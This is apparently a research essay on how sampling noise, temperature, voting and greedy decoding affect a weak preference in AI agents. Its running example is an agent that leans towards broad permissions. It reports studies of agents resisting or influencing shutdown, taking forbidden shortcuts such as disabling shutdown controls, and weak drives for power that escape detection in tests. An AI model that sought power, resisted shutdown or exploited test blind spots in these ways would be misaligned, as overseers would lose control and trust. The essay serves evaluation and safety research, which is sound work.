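A preference can still enter through the filter. When exactly two tools were suitable, the filter returned only one of them in 46% of cases. If it always left out the same tool, the other would receive 73% of the calls even though the draw was fair. In the permission example, a filter that wrongly dropped "narrow" in 10% of cases and never dropped "broad" would produce a broad request 55% of the time, more than the 52.5% that the original preference produced.

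Foster gave the models a tool for drawing a random number between 0 and 1 and asked them to choose between two options with stated probabilities. With the tool, the average gap between the models' choice frequencies and the stated probabilities fell from between 15.5 and 18.7 percentage points to between 0.9 and 3.0, about what an exact procedure would produce with so few choices.

But a model may not use the tool when it already prefers an option. In the game, Gemma 4 used it for 98% of its choices when neither option was better, but for only 7% when one prize was larger. Software that always makes the draw avoids this problem.

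An agent that sees its earlier choices can split them evenly without choosing at random, so showing it that history is a poor substitute for a random draw. Foster asked six models to choose between two options ten times in a row with equal probability, while showing them their earlier choices. Five of the six chose each option about half the time, but mostly by alternating. Gemma 4 chose each option exactly five times in all 48 of its sequences, whereas fair coin flips would produce that split only about a quarter of the time.

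An even draw makes sense for five equivalent weather services, but it would give the permission agent unneeded access half the time. A developer who wants narrow permissions should write a rule that requires them.

### Resampling and other sources of variation

*The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands models recommend, separates variation due to random sampling from variation due to prompt wording, the choice of model, and changes in a model over time. Repeating one prompt averages out only the sampling variation.

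Changes to a model over time are easy to mistake for noise. In early runs of the *BiasBusters* experiment, DeepSeek's choices varied unusually widely in some groups because the company had updated the model between runs without announcing it.

In *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses*, Żatuchin (2026) used an automatic classifier to score the sentiment of 12,933 answers about 20 brands. The study estimated that the language of the question accounted for 26.5% of the variance in scores, the provider for 1.6%, the brand for 1.5% and the prompt for 1.1%. The scores do not show whether the model recommended the brand.

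The remaining 69.3% includes both resampling and interactions, such as a brand that scores lower in only one language, so Żatuchin warns against attributing all of it to resampling. The language figure is also less certain than it appears, because it fell to 5.1% without the English answers and the classifier may score English text differently. Żatuchin has since withdrawn an earlier analysis of how many repeats an audit needs. The corrected results therefore don't show how resampling compares with the other sources.

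In Chu and Hou's experiments, product quality explained 82.4% of the variation in rankings, list position 6.5% and brand 1.2%. The remaining 9.9%, which also includes interactions, is a rough upper limit on the contribution of resampling in that setting.

A cue that explains 1.2% of the variance can still settle nearly all the close choices, because such percentages depend on what the experimenters vary. Chu and Hou included large differences in quality, so brand explained little overall. In their trials with identical products, the brand name decided every recommendation.

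### Which apparent ties are real

An even split points to a real near-tie only if it persists when the order, labels and wording stay fixed. In Foster's results for the symmetric game, Gemini 3.8 Flash chose one option in 49% of 120 replies as the matching player, but it picked whichever option came first in 119 of them, so the even split came from changing the order. As the mismatching player, it chose one option in 55% of replies and picked the first-listed option in 70 of 120 (58%). This may be a real near-tie, since the choice seems close to balanced, but ten replies to each version of the prompt are too few to rule out smaller effects of the letters.

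Ansari's calculations also found some real near-ties. In one base model, OLMo-2-7B, the most likely of the 30 integers had a probability of only 4.5%, compared with 3.3% if all were equally likely. Ansari also ran greedy decoding on two machines with different chips, software and number formats, and the results matched in 117 of 125 cases. In the other eight, the leading candidates were so close that the differences in arithmetic reversed their order.

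Noise thus does settle some choices, but position or wording accounts for many of the splits that look even when pooled.

### A weak preference among other cues

Suppose the permission agent has its usual preference of 0.1 for "broad", and that the option listed first also gains a fixed amount over the other. The gap is then 0.1 plus this amount when "broad" comes first, and 0.1 minus it when "narrow" comes first. If the agent names its choice with a single token, it requests the broad permission this often:

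| Advantage of being first | "Broad" first, T = 1 | "Narrow" first, T = 1 | Average, T = 1 | Average, T = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.5% | 52.5% | 52.5% | 88.1% |
| 0.3 | 59.9% | 45.0% | 52.4% | 50.9% |
| 3 | 95.7% | 5.2% | 50.5% | 50.0% |

At a temperature of 1, an advantage of 0.3 for the first option barely changes the average, but it reverses the agent's usual choice when "narrow" comes first. If software always listed the permissions in that order, the agent would lean towards narrow access despite its preference for broad access. With an advantage of 3, the preference has almost no effect in either order, and the average excess of broad requests shrinks from 2.5 points to about 0.5.

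Lowering the temperature makes the preference much more visible when no other cue is present. If there is also a position cue three times as large, lowering the temperature makes the preference much less visible, because the agent then follows the order of the list almost every time. Greedy decoding with exact arithmetic would follow the larger cue in every run.

Like position, a familiar name, a label or a close match between a tool's description and the request can add to or subtract from the gap. If these cues favour "broad" in some prompts and "narrow" in others, they can partly cancel over many prompts, but repeating a single prompt never cancels them.

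Some cues may also consistently accompany broad access. For example, a tool that covers every repository might have a more general description that matches more user requests. An agent that favoured matching descriptions would then request broad access more often across many prompts, and its choices could look just like those of an agent with a weak preference for power.

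## Whether noise dilutes a weak preference

Sampling dilutes a weak preference in a single decision but does not remove it. Without noise, a preference of 0.1 would make the permission agent request broad access every time, 50 percentage points above even odds. Sampling at a temperature of 1 reduces that margin to 2.5 points. Greedy decoding can preserve the full margin, because it makes the same choice every time when the gap is well above σ, the typical numerical perturbation. This happens for the permission agent in FP16, but with BF16 rounding it would request broad access about 88% of the time.

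A deployed agent makes many such decisions, and over many decisions the preference and the noise add up differently.

### Many independent decisions

If each broad request counts as +1 and each narrow request as −1, and p is the chance of a broad request, then the average count per decision is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. Over N independent decisions, broad requests outnumber narrow ones by N(2p − 1) on average. The variance of a single count is almost exactly 1 when p is near one half, and variances of independent decisions add, so the total typically differs from its average by about √N.

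With p at 0.525, this gives:

| Neutral decisions | Average surplus of broad requests | Random spread | Surplus divided by spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 400 | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 100 | 5 |
| 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 1,000 | 50 |

Over 100 decisions, luck affects the totals more than the preference does. Over 10,000, the chance that narrow requests outnumber broad ones is less than one in a million. A surplus of 500 broad requests means that the agent chose the broad permission in about 250 cases where an indifferent agent would have chosen the narrow one.

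A higher temperature only delays the point at which the surplus stands out from the spread. At a temperature of 2, the surplus over 10,000 decisions halves to 250 while the spread stays at about 100, so the agent needs four times as many decisions to reach the same ratio of surplus to spread. The noise still removes most of the preference's effect, since an agent with the same preference and no noise would have a surplus of 10,000.

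### Voting

Many systems deliberately cancel noise by majority voting, also called self-consistency, which keeps the most common answer from several runs. Three votes would barely strengthen the permission agent's preference, but at a temperature of 1 the effect grows with the number of votes:

| Votes per decision | Broad permission wins | Temperature with the same effect on a single sample |
|---|---|---|
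| 1 | 52.5% | 1 |
| 11 | 57% | 0.37 |
| 101 | 69% | 0.12 |
| 1,001 | 94% | 0.036 |

The last column applies to a choice made with one token. When the agent reasons first, lowering the temperature can change which action is more common, as in the example with several opening sentences. Voting can't, because it always strengthens the action that independent runs already take more often.

In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) measured this amplification on 198 graduate-level science questions. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B answered each question at least 64 times at a temperature of 0.7. Voting over 64 answers was less likely to give the correct result than a single answer on 56.6% of questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. When a model's most common answer is wrong, extra votes make that answer more likely to win.

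Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. The headline percentages count all losses equally, so a question that falls from 2% correct to 0% counts as much as one that falls 47 points, Qwen's largest drop. The experiment measured errors rather than preferences between acceptable options, but the arithmetic of voting is the same for both.

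Bahuguna also recorded the log-probability gap between answer letters when Qwen gave its answer. In samples that disagreed with the most common answer to their question, the median gap was at least 20.4, so sampling noise had almost no effect on that token. The disagreement must have arisen earlier, in the reasoning, and voting over complete runs averages out noise from the reasoning too.

### Selection by the same model

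A system can also draft several candidates and keep the best one. Yu, Tan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Extending Test-Time Scaling* with Gemini 2.5 Pro on Olympiad problems. In one version, the model wrote five solutions per round and chose the best itself. They measured accuracy, but if the options were all acceptable, the same setup would let a preference affect the result both when the model writes the candidates and when it judges them.

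If the permission agent drafts two plans and they differ, a scorer with the same preference of 0.1 and the same temperature picks the broad plan 52.5% of the time. This raises the final share of broad requests from 52.5% to 53.7%. As the number of drafts grows, the share approaches 55.0%, as if the two preferences added up to a gap of 0.2.

A scorer without noise has a much larger effect. If it always ranks a broad plan above an equally good narrow one, the agent makes a broad request 77% of the time with two drafts and 97.6% of the time with five. Nearly all of this comes from the scorer, because five drafts from a writer equally likely to draft either kind of plan would still include a broad one 96.9% of the time.

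Adding more judges doesn't reliably help. *Judging with Many Minds* (2025) describes bias amplification in groups of language-model judges as a general phenomenon that may not be limited to weak models. When one final judge instead selected from or combined the others' verdicts, consistency was generally about the same as with a single strong judge.

### Steps that cannot be undone

The surplus calculation assumes that a broad request and a narrow one offset each other, which is false if broad access is permanent. An agent that requests the narrow permission today may face the same choice tomorrow, but one that has obtained broad access keeps it.

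| Times offered | Taken at least once, even odds | Taken at least once, preference of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 52.5% |
| 2 | 75.0% | 77.4% |
| 5 | 96.9% | 97.6% |
| 10 | 99.90% | 99.94% |

After five offers, the agent would almost certainly have taken the irreversible step by chance alone, and the preference raises that probability by less than one percentage point. It also brings the step forward slightly, from an average of 2 offers to 1.9. If the agent instead chooses between two steps and either choice is final, there is only one draw, so the preference keeps its full effect of 2.5 percentage points.

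Noise is also a larger danger than the preference when the task favours the safe option. In the earlier case, where the narrow permission scores 4 higher, an agent without the preference requests the broad one in 1.8% of runs at a temperature of 1. Over 100 independent offers, it has an 83.7% chance of doing so at least once, and the preference raises this to 86.5%. At a temperature of 0.5, the chance is 3.3% without the preference and 4.0% with it. Lowering the temperature therefore prevents far more irreversible steps here than removing the preference would.

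How often access is revoked changes the outcome more than the preference does. If administrators withdraw a broad permission after 5% of tasks, and an agent without one chooses again on each task, an indifferent agent holds broad access 90.9% of the time in the long run and one with the weak preference holds it 91.3% of the time. If the permission instead expires after every task, those shares fall to 50% and 52.5%.

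### Correlated decisions

The noise in separate decisions often has a common source. Agents may share a seed, a server whose load determines how the arithmetic is carried out, or a prompt template that always lists the broad option first. Shared noise pushes many decisions the same way, so it doesn't cancel out.

If every pair of decisions has a correlation of r, from 0 for independent decisions to 1 for identical ones, the random spread becomes

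√(N(1 + (N − 1)r)).

If r is just 0.01, the spread over 10,000 decisions is about 1,005 instead of 100. The average surplus is still 500, but narrow requests would outnumber broad ones in about three batches in ten. The result would be no more predictable with a million decisions, because the surplus and the spread now both grow in proportion to N.

Correlation therefore concentrates the effect of a preference without reducing its average. Greedy decoding on a single arithmetic path is the extreme case, because the agents then request the broad permission every time or never. Granting many broad permissions at once is worse than granting the same number over time if the harm grows disproportionately, for example because one attacker could exploit them all.

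A preference shared between agents is a separate problem from shared noise. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) makes a similar distinction for wrong answers, between a bias shared by all samples and errors correlated between samples. Averaging over more runs removes neither. Mixing models from different companies might help, but it cancels a preference only if the models lean in different directions.

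### Societies of agents

When agents see one another's choices, each decision also affects the next. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues studied this in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (May 2026), using nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions, such as "capitalism" and "socialism" or "cats" and "dogs". Each simulated society had 50 copies of one model. At every step, the software picked one agent, showed it all the other agents' current opinions in random order under random names, and asked which opinion it supported. Agents had no memory of earlier steps.

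The researchers then fitted a curve to how often an agent chose the first opinion:

P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}.

Here m is the first opinion's lead among the agents, from −1 when no agent holds that opinion to 1 when all do, and tanh is an S-shaped function. The majority force β measures how strongly an agent follows the others. The individual bias h is the agent's own lean, in the same units as m, so an h of 0.1 cancels a 55 to 45 majority for the other side. The formula fitted almost all the models and opinions well. It is equivalent to the logistic formula for sampling, with 2β(m + h) in place of g/T.

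When β is above 1, a group can greatly amplify a weak preference. For example, if agents choose broad access 52.5% of the time when the others are evenly split, and the majority force is given an invented value of 1.5, the equation for a large group has one stable state in which about 94% choose broad access and another in which only about 8% do. The tipping point between them is at roughly 45% broad. If 50 such agents each made a first choice alone, about one group in seven would start on the narrow side of that point, and many of those groups would probably stay there. The weak preference therefore makes the broad outcome more likely, but chance differences in the first choices can still lead a group to the narrow one.

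De Marzo and colleagues saw both kinds of outcome. On one question about gender, societies of agents running Google's Gemma 3 27B always settled on the same side when they started evenly split. When about 90% of the agents started on the opposite side, nearly all the societies stayed there. The researchers estimate that societies can remain on the side the model is biased against for more than 60% of the opinion pairs in Gemma and about 30% in GPT-5 mini.

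In smaller experiments, too, the group's bias sometimes differed from the individual's. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) reports collective biases among agents that looked unbiased in their first interaction. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) found that interaction among 24 agents could amplify or reverse an individual bias, or create a bias where there was none. Mixing models may offer only limited protection against collective bias, because in the May 2026 experiments the individual biases of most pairs of models were positively correlated across topics, most strongly within a model family.

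### Three temperatures, one curve

The same study provides a test of the simple formula for temperature. De Marzo and colleagues repeated some of their measurements with Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B at temperatures of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. The curves overlapped closely, and β and h barely changed.

If sampling a token from fixed scores were the only noise, β would have been five times as large at temperature 0.1 as at 0.5, because the formula divides every gap by the temperature. Most of the variation probably came from the reshuffled lists and changing names, which can move the gap as other position and label cues do.

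Such variation also dilutes a preference, and temperature hardly changes the result. Suppose the permission agent's gap averages 0.1 but varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 3. Sampling adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.18 at a temperature of 0.1 and 0.91 at 0.5. The standard deviations of independent noise sources combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the totals are about 3.0 and 3.1. The agent therefore requests broad access in about 51.3% of runs at both temperatures, whereas the simple formula with a fixed gap gives 73.1% and 55.0%.

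In practice, lowering the temperature may sharpen a weak preference much less than the formula predicts, and raising it may also dilute the preference less. The formula still describes each exact prompt taken alone. The test covered only two models, three opinion pairs and temperatures up to 0.5. Some differences would also be hard to see in curves that are already close to 0% or 100% over much of their range.

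Higher temperatures did matter in a related experiment. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, had ten copies of GPT-4.1 nano propose stock portfolios and revise them over seven rounds after reading one another's proposals. Okawa varied the temperature from 0 to 1.5 and ran 50 debates. At low temperatures, a modest initial tilt towards American companies became a consensus within one or two rounds. At temperatures such as 0.8 and 1.4, the groups resisted that tilt better. Groups of six GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 agents that judged the quality of answers showed the same pattern with a bias towards their own model's writing. In both tasks, the low-temperature groups also performed worse.

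Okawa represents a weak preference as a fixed addition to the score of certain options and sets β equal to 1/T. The overlapping curves in De Marzo and colleagues' study suggest that this equality can fail at low temperatures. The two results are otherwise compatible, since the biased consensus appeared mainly at temperatures below 0.5, where De Marzo and colleagues found little change. Together they suggest that enough noise can stop agents from copying one another into a consensus, but that it leaves each agent's own bias in place.

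### Training agents to choose at random

Some researchers want agents to choose at random as a safety measure. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) proposed training agents to have no preference about how long they run before someone shuts them down, but still to do their task as well as they can within a run of any given length. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) explains that resisting shutdown often means trying to run longer for some future gain, so an agent neutral about length would lack that motive.

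The training uses small grids in which an agent collects coins and can press a button that delays shutdown. It repeats the same grid many times without letting the agent see its earlier choices. For a coin of value c, the reward is

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/M,

where λ is a number below 1, i is the number of the current attempt, a is how often the agent has already chosen this run length, k is the number of lengths available, and M is the most the agent could collect in a run of this length. With λ at 0.9 and two lengths, an agent that chose the long run on both of its first two attempts has its third reward multiplied by 0.9 if it chooses the long run again and by 1.11 if it chooses the short one. Dividing by M removes the advantage of having more time to collect coins. Because the agent can't see its past choices, it can't simply alternate, as Foster's models did when they could see theirs.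 The best policy is to pick a length at random and then collect as much as possible.

*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended this to a language model, Llama-3.2-3B, by describing the grids in words. With ordinary rewards, the model chose the longer run in all 1,000 test prompts. With the new reward, it chose the best long run 436 times and the best short one 564 times. In another 100 prompts, it could influence a human overseer to keep itself running. The share in which it did so fell from 91% to 47%.

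The project's later results, posted on the forum LessWrong as *Towards shutdownable agents*, cover two larger models and a harder test. In 500 new prompts, each model could make a longer run more likely by accepting a lower score at every run length. The researchers read the probability of each option directly instead of sampling:

| Model | Average probability of influencing shutdown, before and after | Prompts where it was the likeliest option, before and after |
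|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62% → 30% | 59% → 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 42% → 23% | 53% → 0% |

These results show that trained randomness differs from noise added during decoding because training changes the scores. Training could therefore push an unwanted option well below even odds, while extra sampling noise would have pulled it back towards them. The trained Qwen model would influence shutdown on about 1% of the prompts under greedy decoding, but on about 30% when sampling at a temperature of 1. An agent with a 30% chance of acting at each opportunity would have an 83% chance of acting at least once in five opportunities.

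However, greedy decoding would remove the randomness that the training is meant to produce. If a model gave the longer run a probability of 48.7% on some prompt, it would always choose the shorter one on that prompt.

The project measures neutrality by entropy, which is 1 for an even choice between two lengths and 0 when the agent always chooses the same one. Like the agreement measures, this score barely changes with a small tilt. An agent that chose the longer run 52.5% of the time would score 0.998, the same as the trained Qwen model. The project also defines preference differently from the way it is defined here. It counts an agent as preferring an option only if the agent always chooses it, so a steady lean of 2.5 percentage points counts as a lack of preference.

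An agent can be neutral about shutdown without being neutral about power. A commenter replying below the post accepts that such an agent would create copies of itself if that looked useful enough at every run length, but adds that it wouldn't use extra resources to hide them and that exact copies would be neutral too.

### A weak drive for power

No published experiment appears to have varied decoding noise while measuring a weak drive for power. Okawa's debates come closest, but they concern company nationality and a model's preference for its own writing. Applying the argument to power therefore relies on the arithmetic and on tests that held the decoding settings fixed.

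In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven realistic computer tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut such as taking another team's budget or disabling a shutdown control. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. They took it in 4 of 210 runs when the official procedure was open and policy forbade the shortcut, and in 37 of 210 when the official procedure could not succeed.

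Two of the conditions bear on whether models want such control for its own sake. When policy allowed the shortcut and it helped with the task, the models took it in about 8% of runs. When policy allowed it but it was useless, the reported differences imply that they took it in about 1 run in 210. This is some evidence against a general preference for extra control in these models. But the useless shortcut usually took an extra action, whereas the permission agent has to request one of the two permissions anyway. A weak preference would show up much more readily in that kind of choice, and Yang and colleagues did find frequent unnecessary use of higher-privilege tools.

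The best argument that noise keeps a weak drive harmless is that it breaks up long sequences of choices the drive would otherwise complete. If gaining control required ten particular choices, each neutral for the task, an agent with the usual preference would make all ten in 0.16% of runs at a temperature of 1, compared with 0.10% for an indifferent agent and 100% for an agent with the same preference and no noise. A weak drive hardly matters anyway where the task clearly favours one option, and most of the surplus disappears if permissions expire.

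This protection depends on the noise staying in the system, and developers have good reasons to remove it. With a majority vote over 101 samples at each of the ten steps, the agent would complete the sequence in about 2.5% of runs, and with 1,001 samples in about 56%. Lower temperatures, a scorer with the same preference, and agents that copy one another can have similar effects. Developers would use any of these to make the agent more accurate or consistent, without intending to strengthen a drive they may not know about.

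Power may also build up without a plan. If different agents obtain ten broad permissions, in any order, whoever controls those agents still has all ten. If the permissions last, random choices accumulate them almost as fast as a weak drive would. The case for harmlessness is therefore persuasive only when decisions are few or reversible, the agents don't influence one another, and nothing downstream averages out the noise. Large deployments often fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

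Even where noise dilutes a preference, it is a poor substitute for changing the scores, because it cannot make the preferred option the less likely one. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues repeated the blocked-procedure condition with two Gemini models, which took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Adding a reminder of the policy reduced this to 4 of 18.

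## Whether noise hides a weak preference from a tester

A preference can change an agent's totals and still go unnoticed in a test. At a temperature of 1, the permission agent's surplus of broad requests is unmistakable over 10,000 neutral decisions, but a tester who watches only 100 of them will usually miss it. Greedy decoding can let a preference take full effect, but a tester who repeats one prompt can't tell whether the gap is 0.1 or 10.

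### How many runs a test needs

Suppose a tester runs the agent n times and asks whether the share of broad requests differs from 50%. For an indifferent agent, the observed share typically misses 50% by 0.5/√n, its standard error. At the usual 5% significance level, the tester reports a preference only if the share is more than 1.96 standard errors from 50%, which happens by luck in 5% of tests. To detect a real tilt of t in 80% of tests (a power of 80%), the true share must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold. The tilt must therefore equal 2.8 standard errors:

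t = 2.8 × 0.5/√n, which gives n = (1.4/t)².

Telling 52.5% from even odds takes about 3,100 independent runs. A share of 55% takes about 780, and a share of 62% about 130. With fewer runs, the permission agent usually passes as indifferent:

| Runs | Chance of detecting a share of 52.5% |
|---|---|
| 100 | 8% |
| 400 | 17% |
| 1,000 | 35% |
| 3,100 | 80% |
| 10,000 | 99.9% |

A significant result from 100 runs would also be misleading. To reach significance, the observed share would have to be about 60% or higher (or 40% or lower), so the tester would overestimate the size of the tilt at least fourfold. About one in eleven significant results would wrongly indicate a preference for the narrow permission.

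These figures assume independent runs. If every pair of runs has a correlation of r, even an unlimited number of runs gives no more information than 1/r independent ones. A correlation of 0.001, perhaps from shared server load, would keep the chance of detection at about 35% however long the test continued. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* argues that evaluations too often treat language models as deterministic functions, and that the statistical tools for doing better already exist.

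When the choice is a single token, the test needs far fewer runs at a lower temperature. The tilt is about g/(4T), so the number of runs is about 31 × (T/g)². Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.2 raises the share of broad requests from 52.5% to 62.2% and cuts the test from about 3,100 runs to about 130. The tester can then calculate the gap, 0.2 × ln(0.622/0.378) = 0.1, and predict the share at any other temperature.

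This shortcut can fail badly if the agent reasons first. In the earlier example with four openings, the agent requests broad access in 40% of runs at a temperature of 1 but in 91% at 0.2. A tester using the lower temperature would quickly conclude that the agent strongly prefers broad access, even though it usually chooses narrow access at its normal temperature.

### How greedy tests mislead

Testing an agent with greedy decoding can make a trivial preference look like a fixed rule. If the arithmetic is precise enough, an agent whose logits for two requests differ by 0.05 makes the same request in every run, and so does an agent whose logits differ by 5. At a temperature of 1, the first would make that request 51.2% of the time and the second 99.3%.

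A greedy test also misses the agent's second choice. If "broad" trailed by 0.1, the agent would request it in 47.5% of sampled runs but in no greedy runs. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave several models 313 harmful requests. Under greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of them harmfully. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request at a temperature of 1, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests.

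This shows that many requests that looked safe can produce harmful answers, but it doesn't show that sampling makes a typical answer more harmful, because it compares one attempt with 10,000. An answer with a probability of one in 10,000 has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 10,000 attempts. Similarly, an automatic judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would mark 63% of requests even if the model never misbehaved.

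Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026), in *Instrumenting Failure*, ran the same tests at temperatures of 0 and 0.2. Three open models of 12 to 14 billion parameters played five small games with hidden information, including two simplified forms of poker, against four opponents. The researchers used a measure called the state-blind share to estimate how often a model ignored its situation. They grouped decisions made from the same seat with the same legal actions. If the model took the same action on every prompt in a group, they counted all the group's decisions as state-blind.

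At temperature zero, the share was 100% in 16 of the 46 combinations of model, game and opponent that could be assessed. At 0.2, it was 100% in only 5 of 50. For OLMo-2-13B in Kuhn poker, the simplest game, the share fell from 100% to zero.

A little randomness could make OLMo seem to pay attention to its cards when it does not. If the scoring follows the definition literally, a single stray action removes a whole group from the state-blind count, and each combination covered 10,000 hands. Suppose a group contains 5,000 decisions and the second action always trails by 1.4 logits, whatever the cards. At a temperature of 0.2, the model samples that action about once in 1,100 decisions. There is then about a 99% chance that the action appears at least once and the group stops counting as state-blind, although the cards had no effect.

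Prompt wording mattered as much as temperature. With an earlier version of the prompts, OLMo's share in Kuhn poker was between 0 and 37%, depending on the opponent, and Mistral's was 100%. With the later version, OLMo's share was higher than Mistral's. Constant play was not always a mistake, since in 8 of the 46 combinations the most likely action in a near-optimal strategy never varied. Kingston and colleagues treat the measure as describing a model, a prompt and a decoding setting together, and advise checking results at a second temperature.

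### Whether deterministic inference conceals rare behaviour

*Stochastic CHAOS* turns the second failure of greedy tests into a general case against deterministic inference. A language model defines a distribution over answers, the argument runs, and a test that looks at one answer per prompt cannot reveal the rest. If a harmful answer has probability q, then k independent samples contain at least one with probability

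1 − (1 − q)^k.

With q at 1% and k at 16, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 15%, but a greedy test measures zero whenever the most likely answer is harmless. Among the seven models in the paper, greedy decoding misses the largest share of the risk in those that appear safest under it. DeepSeek-R1-Distill gives a harmful answer to 3% of attack prompts under greedy decoding, but to 28% when each prompt is sampled eight times and any harmful answer counts. For Phi-2, a weaker model, the figures are 60% and 75%.

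The formula is correct, but the figures are weak evidence. They are captioned as coming from "our simulations", and they compare one greedy answer with the worst of eight. If every prompt had a 4% chance of a harmful answer, eight samples would produce one for 28% of prompts. DeepSeek-R1-Distill's risk from one sampled answer could therefore be barely higher than its greedy risk, or much higher if the harmful answers were concentrated on a few prompts.

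The best reply to *Stochastic CHAOS*, which criticises Thinking Machines Lab's batch-invariant kernels, is that reproducible inference does not require greedy decoding. The kernels make the logits reproducible without changing the sampler. A tester can still sample at a temperature of 1 with thousands of seeds, see the rare behaviour, and then replay the exact run in which it occurred.

Replay lets a tester trace what caused an agent's action. If the agent requests broad access with seed 4,127, the tester can remove one sentence from the prompt, keep the seed, and see whether the request changes. On an ordinary server, a difference in load might have changed the request even without the edit. The edit also changes the scores of later tokens, so one comparison shows only what happened with that seed, but the tester can repeat it with other seeds.

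*Stochastic CHAOS* accepts that deterministic modes are essential for debugging and for checking whether an update has changed a system's behaviour, but opposes making them the norm for deployment and evaluation. It proposes "distributional reproducibility" instead, which means that the frequencies of different outputs stay the same across seeds, hardware and batches. A tester looking for a weak preference needs those frequencies to be stable, and fixed kernels help keep them stable. The paper therefore argues persuasively against testing with one greedy answer, but gives little reason to prefer uncontrolled rounding.

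### Reading the probabilities

A tester who can read log-probabilities doesn't need to count choices. If the choice is a single token, one query gives the gap between the options, even if greedy decoding would never pick one of them. The reading has no sampling error but does have rounding error, so for a gap as small as the permission agent's, the tester should compute the logits in FP32 or average readings over many prompts.

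Kingston and colleagues recorded probabilities as well as actions, and the two gave somewhat different results. In a separate query, they asked each model what it believed about the opponent's hidden cards or moves, then checked whether its action was the best one given that belief. Qwen2.5-14B's greedy actions passed this check 18 percentage points more often than random actions would have, but the advantage was 15 points when calculated from its probabilities. OLMo had no advantage over random actions when judged by its greedy actions, but an advantage of about 3 points when judged by its probabilities.

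When an agent reasons before it acts, its final log-probabilities apply only to the reasoning it sampled. The tester can sample many reasoning texts and average the final probability of "broad" across them. This removes the noise from the last step but not from the reasoning. In the earlier example with two openings, this method would need only about a quarter fewer runs than counting requests, because the opening largely settles the choice. The reduction is much larger when the reasoning leaves the choice open.

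### Swapping order and labels

Since position can outweigh a preference, a tester should present each choice in both orders. A strong position effect pulls the average share of choices closer to 50%, but it cancels out when the tester averages the log-odds. If coming first adds 3 logits to an option, the permission agent's log-odds are 3.1 when "broad" comes first and −2.9 when it comes second, which average to the original 0.1.

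The test still needs more runs because of the position effect, since most runs only reflect that effect. Detecting the preference with 80% power would take about 17,500 runs across the two orders, compared with 3,100 without a position effect. With the position effect, lowering the temperature to 0.5 would raise the number to about 81,000.

To separate a preference for an action from a preference for its label, the tester has to swap the labels as well as the order, so that "A" means the broad permission in half the prompts and the narrow one in the rest. Kingston and colleagues tested order and labels separately. When they reversed the list of options, the three models kept the same action in 71 to 87% of the decisions that could distinguish an effect of position from an effect of the action or its name, and moved to the mirrored position in 2 to 16%. In Leduc poker, Mistral kept its action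 in all 177 decisions compared, so its constant play there came from the action or its name, not its place in the list.

Reversing the list of actions isn't always this informative. In Liar's Dice, where a player may have up to 12 legal actions, Mistral chose neither the same action nor the same position in 90% of cases after the list was reversed. With long lists, a tester needs to try many random orders.

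### Pooling different decisions

Suppose the permission agent's gap averages 0.1 across prompts, but varies with wording and detail, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The agent then leans towards the narrow permission on 37% of prompts. A tester who picked one of these and ran it often enough would confidently report the wrong preference.

The tester can avoid this by collecting many different choices in which both options do the job equally well, and running each once. The cost depends on what the tester records:

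| Recorded once per prompt | Prompts needed, context variation of 0.3 | Prompts needed, context variation of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled choice at a temperature of 1 | about 3,300 | about 15,000 |
| Greedy choice | about 110 | about 11,000 |
| Log-probability gap | about 70 | about 7,100 |

These figures leave out rounding, which would raise the 70 to about 76. Greedy decoding is misleading on a single prompt but works well across many, because variation between prompts replaces the sampler's noise. It then measures how often the broad permission leads, which is on 63% of prompts when the variation is 0.3. When context moves the gap by 3, all three methods need much more testing, and lowering the temperature barely helps.

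The pool should consist of near-ties because lopsided choices provide little evidence of a weak preference. In the earlier case where the task favours the narrow permission by 4, detecting the preference would take about 42,000 runs, even if the tester knew exactly how often an agent without the preference would request broad access. But the tester shouldn't select near-ties by discarding prompts on which the agent favoured one option, because that would remove some of the evidence for the preference. It is safer to have people or other models judge beforehand whether the options are equally good, as Yang and colleagues did for their tools.

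Searching for rare failures calls for allocating runs differently. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) proposes giving extra runs to selected prompts that have had only a few, to find failures that the first pass missed. If a tester used this scheme to estimate an average preference and counted every run equally, the prompts with extra runs would distort the average.

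### Restarting from the same state

An agent may reach the choice between permissions only after dozens of steps. If the tester restarts it from a state saved just before the choice, the agent faces the same situation each time, and each trial takes one step instead of a whole run.

A tester has to restart the agent before the reasoning that leads to the choice. In the example with two openings, an agent restarted after its opening would request broad access 95% or 10% of the time, depending on the opening, and neither figure is close to its overall rate of 54%. These restarts would miss a preference that affects which opening the agent writes, because the saved text already contains the opening.

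Restarting also lets the tester compare two versions of a situation more cleanly. The tester can copy a saved state, change only which tool carries the broad permission, and sample from both copies. The rest of the history affects a given tool's score equally in both copies, as long as the edit doesn't change how the model uses that history. The result applies only to that saved state, so the tester still needs many states to estimate an average preference.

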